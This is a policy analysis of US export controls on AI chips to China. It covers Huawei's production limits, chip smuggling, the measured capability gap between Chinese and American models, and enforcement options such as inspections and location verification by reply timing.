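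| Nvidia graphics cards ordered by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | at most 900,000 |

Legal imports supplied under 3% of the new compute if only the first three rows are counted. Adding the H200s in Hong Kong raises that to 31%. The graphics cards could raise it to 52% if all three million arrived before the end of the year. The estimate for the graphics cards is an upper bound because it assumes each card has the most processing power allowed without a licence. Cards with slow links are also poorly suited to training.

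Washington was not the main obstacle to H200 imports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. According to Deccan Chronicle, Chinese regulators then told companies that they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland. A forecast of imports based only on American policy would therefore have been wrong, even if it predicted that policy correctly.

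China's stock nevertheless grew quickly. Huawei, smugglers and the few licensed H200s together added nearly 1.5 million H100e, equal to about 80% of China's stock at the start of the year. American supply grew even faster. In the third quarter alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped about two million H100e of the AI chips it makes with Google, more than China had in total at the end of 2025.

### What limits Huawei's output

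Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, the midpoint of the one to two million that McGuire assumed in December 2025. It puts Nvidia's output at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100 equivalents. By that estimate, Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, with an upper bound of 6%.

Memory is now the main limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips on top of one another and placing the stack right beside the processor. Three foreign companies dominate production, and the United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Epoch AI works out Huawei's 2026 output from the memory it can get:

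| Chip | Memory | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 344,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About 44% of this "domestic" computing power therefore depends on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before the 2024 restriction, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. So counting only smuggled Nvidia chips understates how much smuggling adds to China's compute.

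The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the least certain entry. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it sells as its own. If the Chinese supply is negligible, Huawei's total falls to about 760,000 H100e.

SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, limits Huawei's output less than it used to. Its production was held back by a poor yield, the share of chips that work, which Mizuho put at around 30% for the 910C in May 2025. Many 910Cs instead contained processors that TSMC had made in Taiwan for Huawei's shell companies. By McGuire's count, TSMC made nearly three million of these processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity by the time they ran out.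 It estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. Even at a 30% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would provide enough processors for nearly three million 910Cs a year, about twice Huawei's expected output.

Huawei also shrank the two processors in each Ascend chip, from about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. Smaller processors are less likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, where defects are scattered randomly, a 30% yield at the old size becomes about 48% at the new one, and each wafer produces 2.7 times as many working processors. But a 950 has 50% of the computing power of an H100, compared with 80% for a 910C, so computing power per wafer rises by only about 70%.

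SMIC cannot easily make up the difference with better manufacturing, because US and allied controls prevent it from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

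Output could therefore stagnate after the foreign stockpile runs out. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million H100e in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled ten times that much HBM, for over $40 billion, it would reach about 11%. These forecasts may be too low because they leave out chips with slower memory, which are half of Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei does not plan to make more of these chips, but it could change its plans during a shortage.

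*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admits supply cannot keep up with demand. The company has still brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but releasing the chip earlier does not provide any more high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Huawei's Ascend 950 is more useful for inference than its arithmetic speed suggests. Per dollar, at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, the 950DT has about as much memory bandwidth as a $40,000 B300 but less than a third of the 4-bit arithmetic speed. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This lets DeepSeek keep more of its Nvidia chips for training.

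Training on Ascends has been harder. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them and went back to Nvidia chips after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a training run. Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on domestic chips suggests that such training has become more feasible, but serving live traffic with a smaller model is not evidence of this.

### The self-reliance objection

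Nvidia has long argued that the controls push China to build its own chips and reduce American companies' revenue and influence. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called the controls "a failure" and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei now says it sells more AI chips in China than Nvidia does, though it concedes that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

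CSIS argues that restrictions spur Chinese innovation, and cites Huawei as evidence. The first Trump administration cut the company off from American technology in 2019, and many people expected it to decline. By 2024 it was selling phones with advanced Chinese-made processors, and one series had 33 Chinese components and five foreign ones. CSIS also points to the memory maker CXMT, which went from almost nothing to 5% of the world market in five years. Chinese state media make the same argument. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who expect further restrictions to prompt more homegrown innovation.

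Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei released the first version of CANN, its software for AI chips, in 2018. Better evidence came in 2026, when Washington offered China the H200 and Beijing kept most of the chips out of the mainland to protect demand for Chinese processors. Selling American chips can do little to discourage self-reliance if the Chinese government won't let companies install them.

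But Beijing made that choice after four years of controls had shown that Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Without the controls, it might have been more relaxed about American chips. Huawei's drive to replace foreign components also sped up after the 2019 restrictions, so it goes too far to say this would have happened anyway. The controls probably made Beijing more determined and gave Chinese companies a reason to put up with worse chips.

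The objection depends on whether that determination produces more chips. At present it mostly does not, because Huawei can already sell everything it makes. A Chinese company that cannot buy an H200 joins Huawei's waiting list, but a longer list does not increase the supply of HBM. Extra demand brings in money for new factories, but the Chinese government was already subsidising those heavily, and the controls on manufacturing equipment limit what the money can buy.

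Selling China chips in large numbers to hold Huawei back would also have left China with far more compute, even if the imports had put Huawei out of business. The three million H200s in McGuire's scenario have 3.4 times the computing power of the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

The objection is stronger on software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Nvidia's software got good partly because leading AI labs used it and reported its faults. Because of the controls, some of China's best engineers now do this for Huawei. HBM shortages do not prevent these software improvements, which would remain if the United States later lifted the controls.

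China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, licensed Hopper chips brought in $2.4 billion, only about 2% of the total. Yet Nvidia's revenue that quarter rose 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. It expects $130 billion in the next quarter without any sales of data-centre chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

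Nvidia sells nearly all the chips it can get made, so a chip that does not go to China usually goes to someone else. It is also hard to argue for now that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to pay for research, because it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, more than twice its forecast operating expenses for the next one. The argument would be stronger in a slump, when Nvidia would have chips to spare and would lose revenue without Chinese customers. It is already stronger for makers of chipmaking equipment, which CSIS says have lost substantial sales.

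**Influence abroad.** Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If other countries build their AI systems on Chinese chips and software, the United States loses some of its power to set conditions on how they use AI. But every Ascend chip Huawei exports leaves one fewer for Chinese developers, who already cannot get enough. McGuire calculated that the 35,000 Nvidia chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the total processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

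This could change by the end of the decade. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but it is 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output and could leave many chips for export.

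## Whether Chinese developers have been slowed

Chinese models trail American ones, as would be expected if having fewer chips slows frontier training. American developers have made every top-scoring model since 2023 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. It is much harder to determine whether the controls caused any of that delay.

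### Measuring the gap

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures by how many days open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. For a given open-weight model, he finds the first public closed model that scored at least as well on an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1, from the American developer Anthropic, had reached 93 days earlier.

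The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Counted from October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to the model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), the gap was 52 days. But a lag in days can be measured only for models that have already been matched. Nobody knows how long Moonshot will need to match Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the same index.

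The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much larger gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April on nine benchmarks and combined the results with a method from school testing. Each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results, then checks when American models reached the same ability. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own test results suggested a gap of about two months, and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an Artificial Analysis index, gives 2.2 months for the same model.

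Most of that disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests. On a public mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without making it much more capable.

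CAISI is not neutral. Like BIS, it belongs to the Commerce Department, and according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said an earlier evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and other organisations have found gaps of similar size in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports an Epoch AI estimate of 160 for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which puts it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

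How well Kimi K3, released in July, compares with American models depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a general text ranking and cost 40% less. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results from British and American government testers, who gave models 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser to exploit. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

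Moonshot had made up much of that difference by autumn. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks and found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier on cyber tasks has "broadly held" since July. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

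| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks, some unpublished | 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | All Chinese models, general index | 7 on average |

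All of these compare public models, and American laboratories have better ones that they hold back. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had anything similar (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Its next flagship for general release, Claude Fable 5, came out in June. General releases would therefore date American progress about two months late. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so the error in the measured gap is only the difference between the two countries' delays, which outsiders cannot see.

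The open-weight gap is also an imperfect measure of the gap between countries, because some Chinese developers keep their best models closed and not all open models are Chinese. Raschka finds that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Amazon can buy all the chips it can pay for, so chip access is not enough to put a developer near the frontier.

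### How large a gap to expect

If US developers have 10 times as much compute as Chinese developers, and American training compute grows fourfold a year, the lag formula gives a lag of 20 months. The measured gaps are less than half that. This doesn't necessarily count against the argument, because the formula compares only compute. A Chinese developer can also use today's methods, so its model should be better than the American model of 20 months ago.

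The formula can include this. If better methods save a constant factor of compute each year, and both countries know them, then:

capability lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly compute growth × yearly gain from methods)

The published estimates of the gain from better methods were roughly 2.5 to 5 times a year. Multiplying that by the fourfold annual growth in compute gives a combined gain of roughly 10 to 20 times a year.

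| US compute advantage | Compute lag | Capability lag, methods gain 2.5× a year | Capability lag, methods gain 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 7 | 17 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 20 | 26 months | 16 months | 12 months |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7. At that ratio, the expected gap is 8 to 10 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is within that range, the average of seven is slightly below it, and Raschka's three is far below it.

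So a gap of several months doesn't refute the first premise, even though it sounds small next to a tenfold difference in chips. The calculation assumes that Chinese developers learn new methods immediately, which is generous to China because American laboratories keep many of their methods secret. If methods spread more slowly, the expected gap would be longer and the measured one more surprising.

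### What developers say and how much compute they use

Chinese developers have complained for years about their access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Around the same time, according to Epoch AI, Zhipu's Tang Jie said that the gap with the United States might be "actually widening".

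Executives have reasons to say they are short of chips, since a shortage makes a good model look more impressive and supports a request for state help. Their companies' behaviour is somewhat better evidence. After Zhipu released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, demand for its coding service overwhelmed its servers, and the company limited new sign-ups to 20% of the previous daily number. The Asia Society commentary that describes this also points to DeepSeek's frequently degraded service. The commentary argues for tighter controls, though, and sudden success could explain both cases, since it can leave any company short of servers.

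A lack of money may have held Zhipu back as much as a lack of chips. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion, which had risen to $65 billion by July. If a company that rich still has to turn customers away, a lack of chips becomes the more likely reason.

Low prices are harder to reconcile with a severe shortage, because a company that cannot serve its customers would normally charge more. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. But anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model and undercut its developer, which keeps prices down. A Chinese open-weight model can also spread widely on servers that its developer doesn't own. According to the Asia Society commentary, Chinese models account for nearly 30%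 of the world's use of open models, but this is weak evidence of how many chips China has.

The clearest sign of a constraint comes from developers' technical reports. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token, so at six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used 32 billion parameters per token and 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two leading Chinese developers thus used about the same amount of compute for models released seven months apart. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in the same month as Kimi K2, took roughly 170 times as much.

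That comparison exaggerates the difference, because Epoch AI thinks xAI used its compute inefficiently. DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model built on V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's "speculative guesstimate" for OpenAI's comparable o1 is ten times that. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between the two countries' largest runs has grown, "though not dramatically so". Outsiders also know less about Chinese models. Epoch AI compared 49 leading Chinese language models with 60 from elsewhere and warned that its coverage of the Chinese ones might be worse.

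The gap also appears in companies' total spending on compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax together. Such low total spending is harder to explain as a choice than small training runs, which could reflect a preference for efficient models.

### DeepSeek and the smuggled Blackwells

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. According to its unnamed sources, smugglers had installed the chips in data centres outside China, let inspectors see them, and then taken the servers apart and shipped the pieces to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres and called the idea "farfetched", though it promised to follow up any tip. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming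 model on Blackwells, probably at a site in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government got this information. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment.

Neither report came with documents, and officials who want tighter controls have a motive to believe the story. But Nvidia's reply is less convincing now, because a few months later prosecutors in the Super Micro case described a scheme using dummy servers that was at least as elaborate.

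If the story is true, the chips would greatly expand what DeepSeek could train, even though they are a tiny share of China's total stock. For example, 5,000 B200s (11,500 H100e) running at 40% utilisation would provide about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, ten times the compute used for V3.

DeepSeek's earlier success needs no smuggling to explain it, since the company could buy H800s legally until late 2023.

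Prices and smuggling also show demand. Leland Miller, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said after the Super Micro charges that such schemes showed "enormous desperation" for advanced chips. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* reports that, according to some China experts, smuggling on this scale would be unnecessary if China had comparable chips. In the same article, Nvidia calls diversion "a losing proposition across the board".

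Buyers in China were paying about 50% above the American price for a B200 server in 2025. That is good evidence that they preferred the chips to whatever they could get legally, but weaker evidence that they were desperate. If a developer could buy as many chips as it liked at that premium, the controls would have the same effect as a 50% tax. The same budget would buy a third less compute and, by the capability formula, that is a delay of about two months. The burden is heavier if large orders are hard to fill at any price, as they may well be for a developer that wants 50,000 matching chips in one place.

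### Training on American models' outputs

A developer short of compute can send a large number of questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers. People in the field loosely call this distillation. The developer's model learns from finished, mostly correct reasoning, which it would otherwise need far more compute to find by trial and error.

Epoch AI's examples suggest that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter version 72.6% and the 1.5-billion-parameter version 28.9%. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit and doubts that distillation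 can make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

The method needs only about 4 billion tokens to pass on much of R1's ability. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and 13 million to MiniMax, which Epoch AI estimates may have collected 100 billion tokens. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios later made the same accusation against Moonshot, according to The Decoder.

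If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a compute disadvantage of 10 to 1 would become an effective one of about 3.3 to 1. The capability formula then gives a gap of five to six months, in the middle of the measured range. Distillation is therefore a good candidate to explain why the real gap is smaller than expected. This doesn't prove it, because a true compute ratio of 3.3 to 1 without distillation would produce the same gap.

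According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak cybersecurity results support the accusation against Moonshot. This is plausible, because Anthropic and OpenAI try to stop their public models from writing exploits, and a model trained on their outputs cannot learn from answers they refuse to give. But Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Zhipu reached this level about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which hardly anyone in China could have used. Zhipu may have learned from other American models in the meantime, but it must have done much of the training itself.

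Distillation also leaves a minimum gap between a developer and its rival. A developer that depends on this method can follow closely but can't overtake, because it has to wait for the rival to release a model, then collect that model's answers and train on them. Epoch AI suggests three months for a training run.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done if they had been free to buy chips. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 helps little, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls and developers everywhere changed their plans. There is also no other country with similar companies and no controls to compare China with.

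Lennart Heim writes in RAND's commentary that the controls have "substantially slowed" China, but he doesn't estimate by how much. A study could test this directly by checking whether Chinese developers with few H800s when the October 2023 rule came out fell behind those with large stocks over the next two years. The effects of the H20 ban in April 2025 and the rental rule in November 2026 could be studied in a similar way. No such study appears to have been published, probably because developers keep their chip holdings secret.

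The effect of the controls can only be estimated roughly. Suppose that without them China would have kept its old share of Nvidia's sales, and the US compute advantage would now be 3 to 1 instead of 7 or 10 to 1. By the capability formula, the controls have then slowed Chinese developers by three to six months. This estimate attributes the whole difference in compute to the controls, although some of it reflects how much more American companies have spent since 2022. By the same formula, smuggling has reduced the delay by about two months.

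People who think the controls have failed point to Kimi and DeepSeek as evidence that China caught up anyway. If they are right, Chinese developers with plenty of chips should do no better than those with few, and the gap should stay the same however much the American compute advantage grows. Amazon's position behind Moonshot supports this view because it suggests that skill counts for a lot. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s it was offered also gives it some support, since a government would be unlikely to risk that if it thought its developers were about to fall hopelessly behind. The premium on smuggled chips and the small training runs are evidence against it.

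Another reading is that the controls reduced China's supply, but developers found ways around the shortage. Besides the A800 and H800, Heim points to the processors TSMC made for Huawei's front company, which he thinks have the computing power of about a million H100s. Chinese companies could stockpile memory because news of the December 2024 restrictions leaked that July. Some companies on the US blacklist built bridges to reach chipmaking equipment in facilities that were not on it.

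Renting chips abroad and distillation also helped. If this reading is right, the gap should widen after a loophole closes, with a delay of perhaps a year while existing chips remain useful. The November 2026 rental rule is a good test. If Chinese developers lose most of their rented Blackwells and their models are still three to eight months behind in early 2028, rental was not what kept them close. American laboratories can test the role of distillation by blocking the accounts that collect their models' answers, or by keeping new models private for longer.

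Heim and Epoch AI also expect the controls to matter more as frontier training runs grow. Epoch AI thinks the gap could widen even at a constant compute ratio if American laboratories use their extra chips to run AI systems as researchers.

So far the measurements don't show that Chinese developers have been slowed. The cybersecurity gap measured by AISI narrowed between 2025 and July 2026 and then held. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the general gap for open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, a change too small to mean much. Chinese models did, however, fall short of Heim's own forecast that they would catch up in 2025. In November of that year, CAISI found that the best of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, was still behind.

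A prediction that the controls will slow Chinese developers later is hard to refute unless it has a date. Runs on a million or more chips should be common in the United States by the end of 2027. If Chinese developers without comparable clusters are still within about four months of American developers on unpublished tests by then, it will be hard to argue that the controls only need more time.

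## What it would take to enforce the restriction

Smugglers may have brought about 550,000 H100e into China in 2026, when its total stock reached about 3.3 million. If American authorities had stopped half of those chips, China would be about one month further behind by the lag formula. Stopping all smuggling year after year would eventually add four to six months to the lag, if smuggled chips would otherwise have kept their 2026 share of new supply.

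### The present system

BIS had a budget of about $122 million in 2025 to enforce controls on chips and thousands of other kinds of goods. The front company in the Super Micro case spent twenty times as much on servers. In 2024 BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and a single officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says that even this would leave BIS short of resources, and criticises its outdated technology.

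In an end-use check, officers visit a buyer abroad to see whether it is genuine and still has the goods. They usually need the host government's consent, so the buyer often knows they are coming. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly had time to set out dummy servers before a Commerce Department inspection, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

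**Licence conditions** bind only exporters who need a licence. Until November 2026, a company could send advanced chips to Malaysia or Thailand without one if the buyer had no Chinese parent, so BIS never reviewed most of the front companies' orders. BIS now has to review many of these sales, which gives its officials more work. A licence also doesn't guarantee that chips stay out of China. Gigabyte, for example, says it had one for the Blackwell rack that ended up in Shanghai.

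**Makers' own checks.** Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does with their chips only if they know it intends to divert them. Under BIS guidance, a company that sees warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid finding out. But knowledge is hard to prove when chips pass through several companies, and a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply many small resellers. Megaspeed passed Nvidia's checks, and an executive allegedly helped it get around Super Micro's.

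Prosecutors usually act after the chips have left the country. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper on locating chips, describes one such case. On October 1, 2026, authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over more than $300 million worth of servers allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

### Certified sellers and tracked shipments

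One proposal is to let only certified distributors sell large numbers of chips, and to make them record each chip's serial number and next buyer. An auditor could then pick chips at random and follow the paperwork from the manufacturer to the final data centre. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such document checks as low, because smugglers can forge the papers. They rate stronger identity checks, in which exporters use software to search company filings for hidden owners, as medium. Independent auditors could do much of this work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

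Certification would mainly hinder small traders, who account for little of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Stricter checks on new customers might have stopped Megaspeed, which accounts for 39% of the list. But a blocked customer can order through another company, as Megaspeed allegedly did, and a smuggler who needs a certified buyer can try to bribe one or take one over.

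Physical trackers help build criminal cases against particular suspects. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden them in some shipments of AI servers. But trackers would not work as routine protection for millions of chips, because smugglers already search for them and most repack the servers anyway.

### Inspections that are hard to stage

An inspector does not have to test every server. If a fraction m of them is missing, the chance that a random sample of n servers includes at least one gap is:

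chance of detection = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If half the servers are dummies, an inspector who tests a random sample of ten has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% are dummies, the inspector needs to test about 60 for a 95% chance.

Physical inspections work only if the inspector chooses the servers on the day and switches them on. After the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend both, along with checking the stickers for tampering and the identity of everyone present. They also suggest randomly asking customers to return a particular chip at short notice. With more time, a customer could fetch the chip from Shenzhen. Video inspections cost less, but a dishonest customer could stage them or generate the video with AI.

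Finding trained inspectors and persuading host governments to accept surprise visits would be harder than paying for the inspections. Even at $100,000 each, 500 inspections a year would cost $50 million, which is small compared with the $11 billion or more of suspected smuggling in 2026.

One proper inspection of the front company's warehouse could have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme, which makes up half of Epoch AI's list. But a single visit is not enough, because smugglers could keep real chips in place until the inspector leaves, as smugglers reportedly did to supply DeepSeek with Blackwells.

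### Rewards for informants

Drivers, warehouse workers and accountants often know about a smuggling scheme long before investigators do. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips. US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sale, so the reward for a tip about the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case could exceed $100 million.

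The government can pay such rewards only from fines it collects. It can collect from an American server maker, but a front company in Bangkok may have no money left. Informants inside China also risk punishment. The rewards should therefore work best against schemes with an accomplice at a large company, though there is no good basis for estimating how many chips they would stop. Smugglers could respond by telling each worker less.

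### Timing a chip's replies

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took:

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 kilometres. The larger figure is the safe one to use, because a radio link can be nearly as fast as light in empty space.

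Whether this is precise enough depends on how far the server is from China.

| Location of the trusted server | Approximate distance to the nearest part of mainland China | A reply faster than this rules out mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 13 milliseconds |
| Osaka | 1,000 km | 6.7 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 5.5 milliseconds |
| Taipei | 180 km | 1.2 milliseconds |

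A data centre in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, could easily reply within 13 milliseconds. Verifying a chip's location is much harder in Taiwan, because a small network delay could make a chip that really is in Taipei look as if it might be in Fujian.

The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. The server can send many requests and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough.

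Rajaraman and colleagues want a stricter system that checks every reply and stops the chip from computing if a reply fails. The server must then allow for normal delays, and each extra millisecond it allows could let the chip be about 100 kilometres of fibre farther from the approved site without being detected. To address this, they propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package and putting a base station at each approved site. In simulations, replies from chips at the approved site varied by only 2.6 milliseconds, and the server rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away. The system would still not distinguish a chip in Taipei from one in Fujian, and nobody has built it. Timing replies over ordinary networks should be enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China.

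Even accurate systems produce false alarms. In the 5G design, a compliant chip fails about one check in a thousand, and the server flags any chip that fails nine of its last thousand checks. If failures are independent, the server wrongly flags a compliant chip about once in every million runs of a thousand checks. With six million chips, that would be about six false alarms per run. But one network fault can make thousands of chips fail together, so the real number could be much higher.

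**Tampering.** The test locates the secret key, so it fails if someone extracts the key and lets another device answer. A check that relies on ordinary software is much easier to defeat, because the data centre's operator can remove the software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that governments need hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, and should not wait for unbreakable hardware. A national laboratory might be able to defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so reliably on tens of thousands would be harder.

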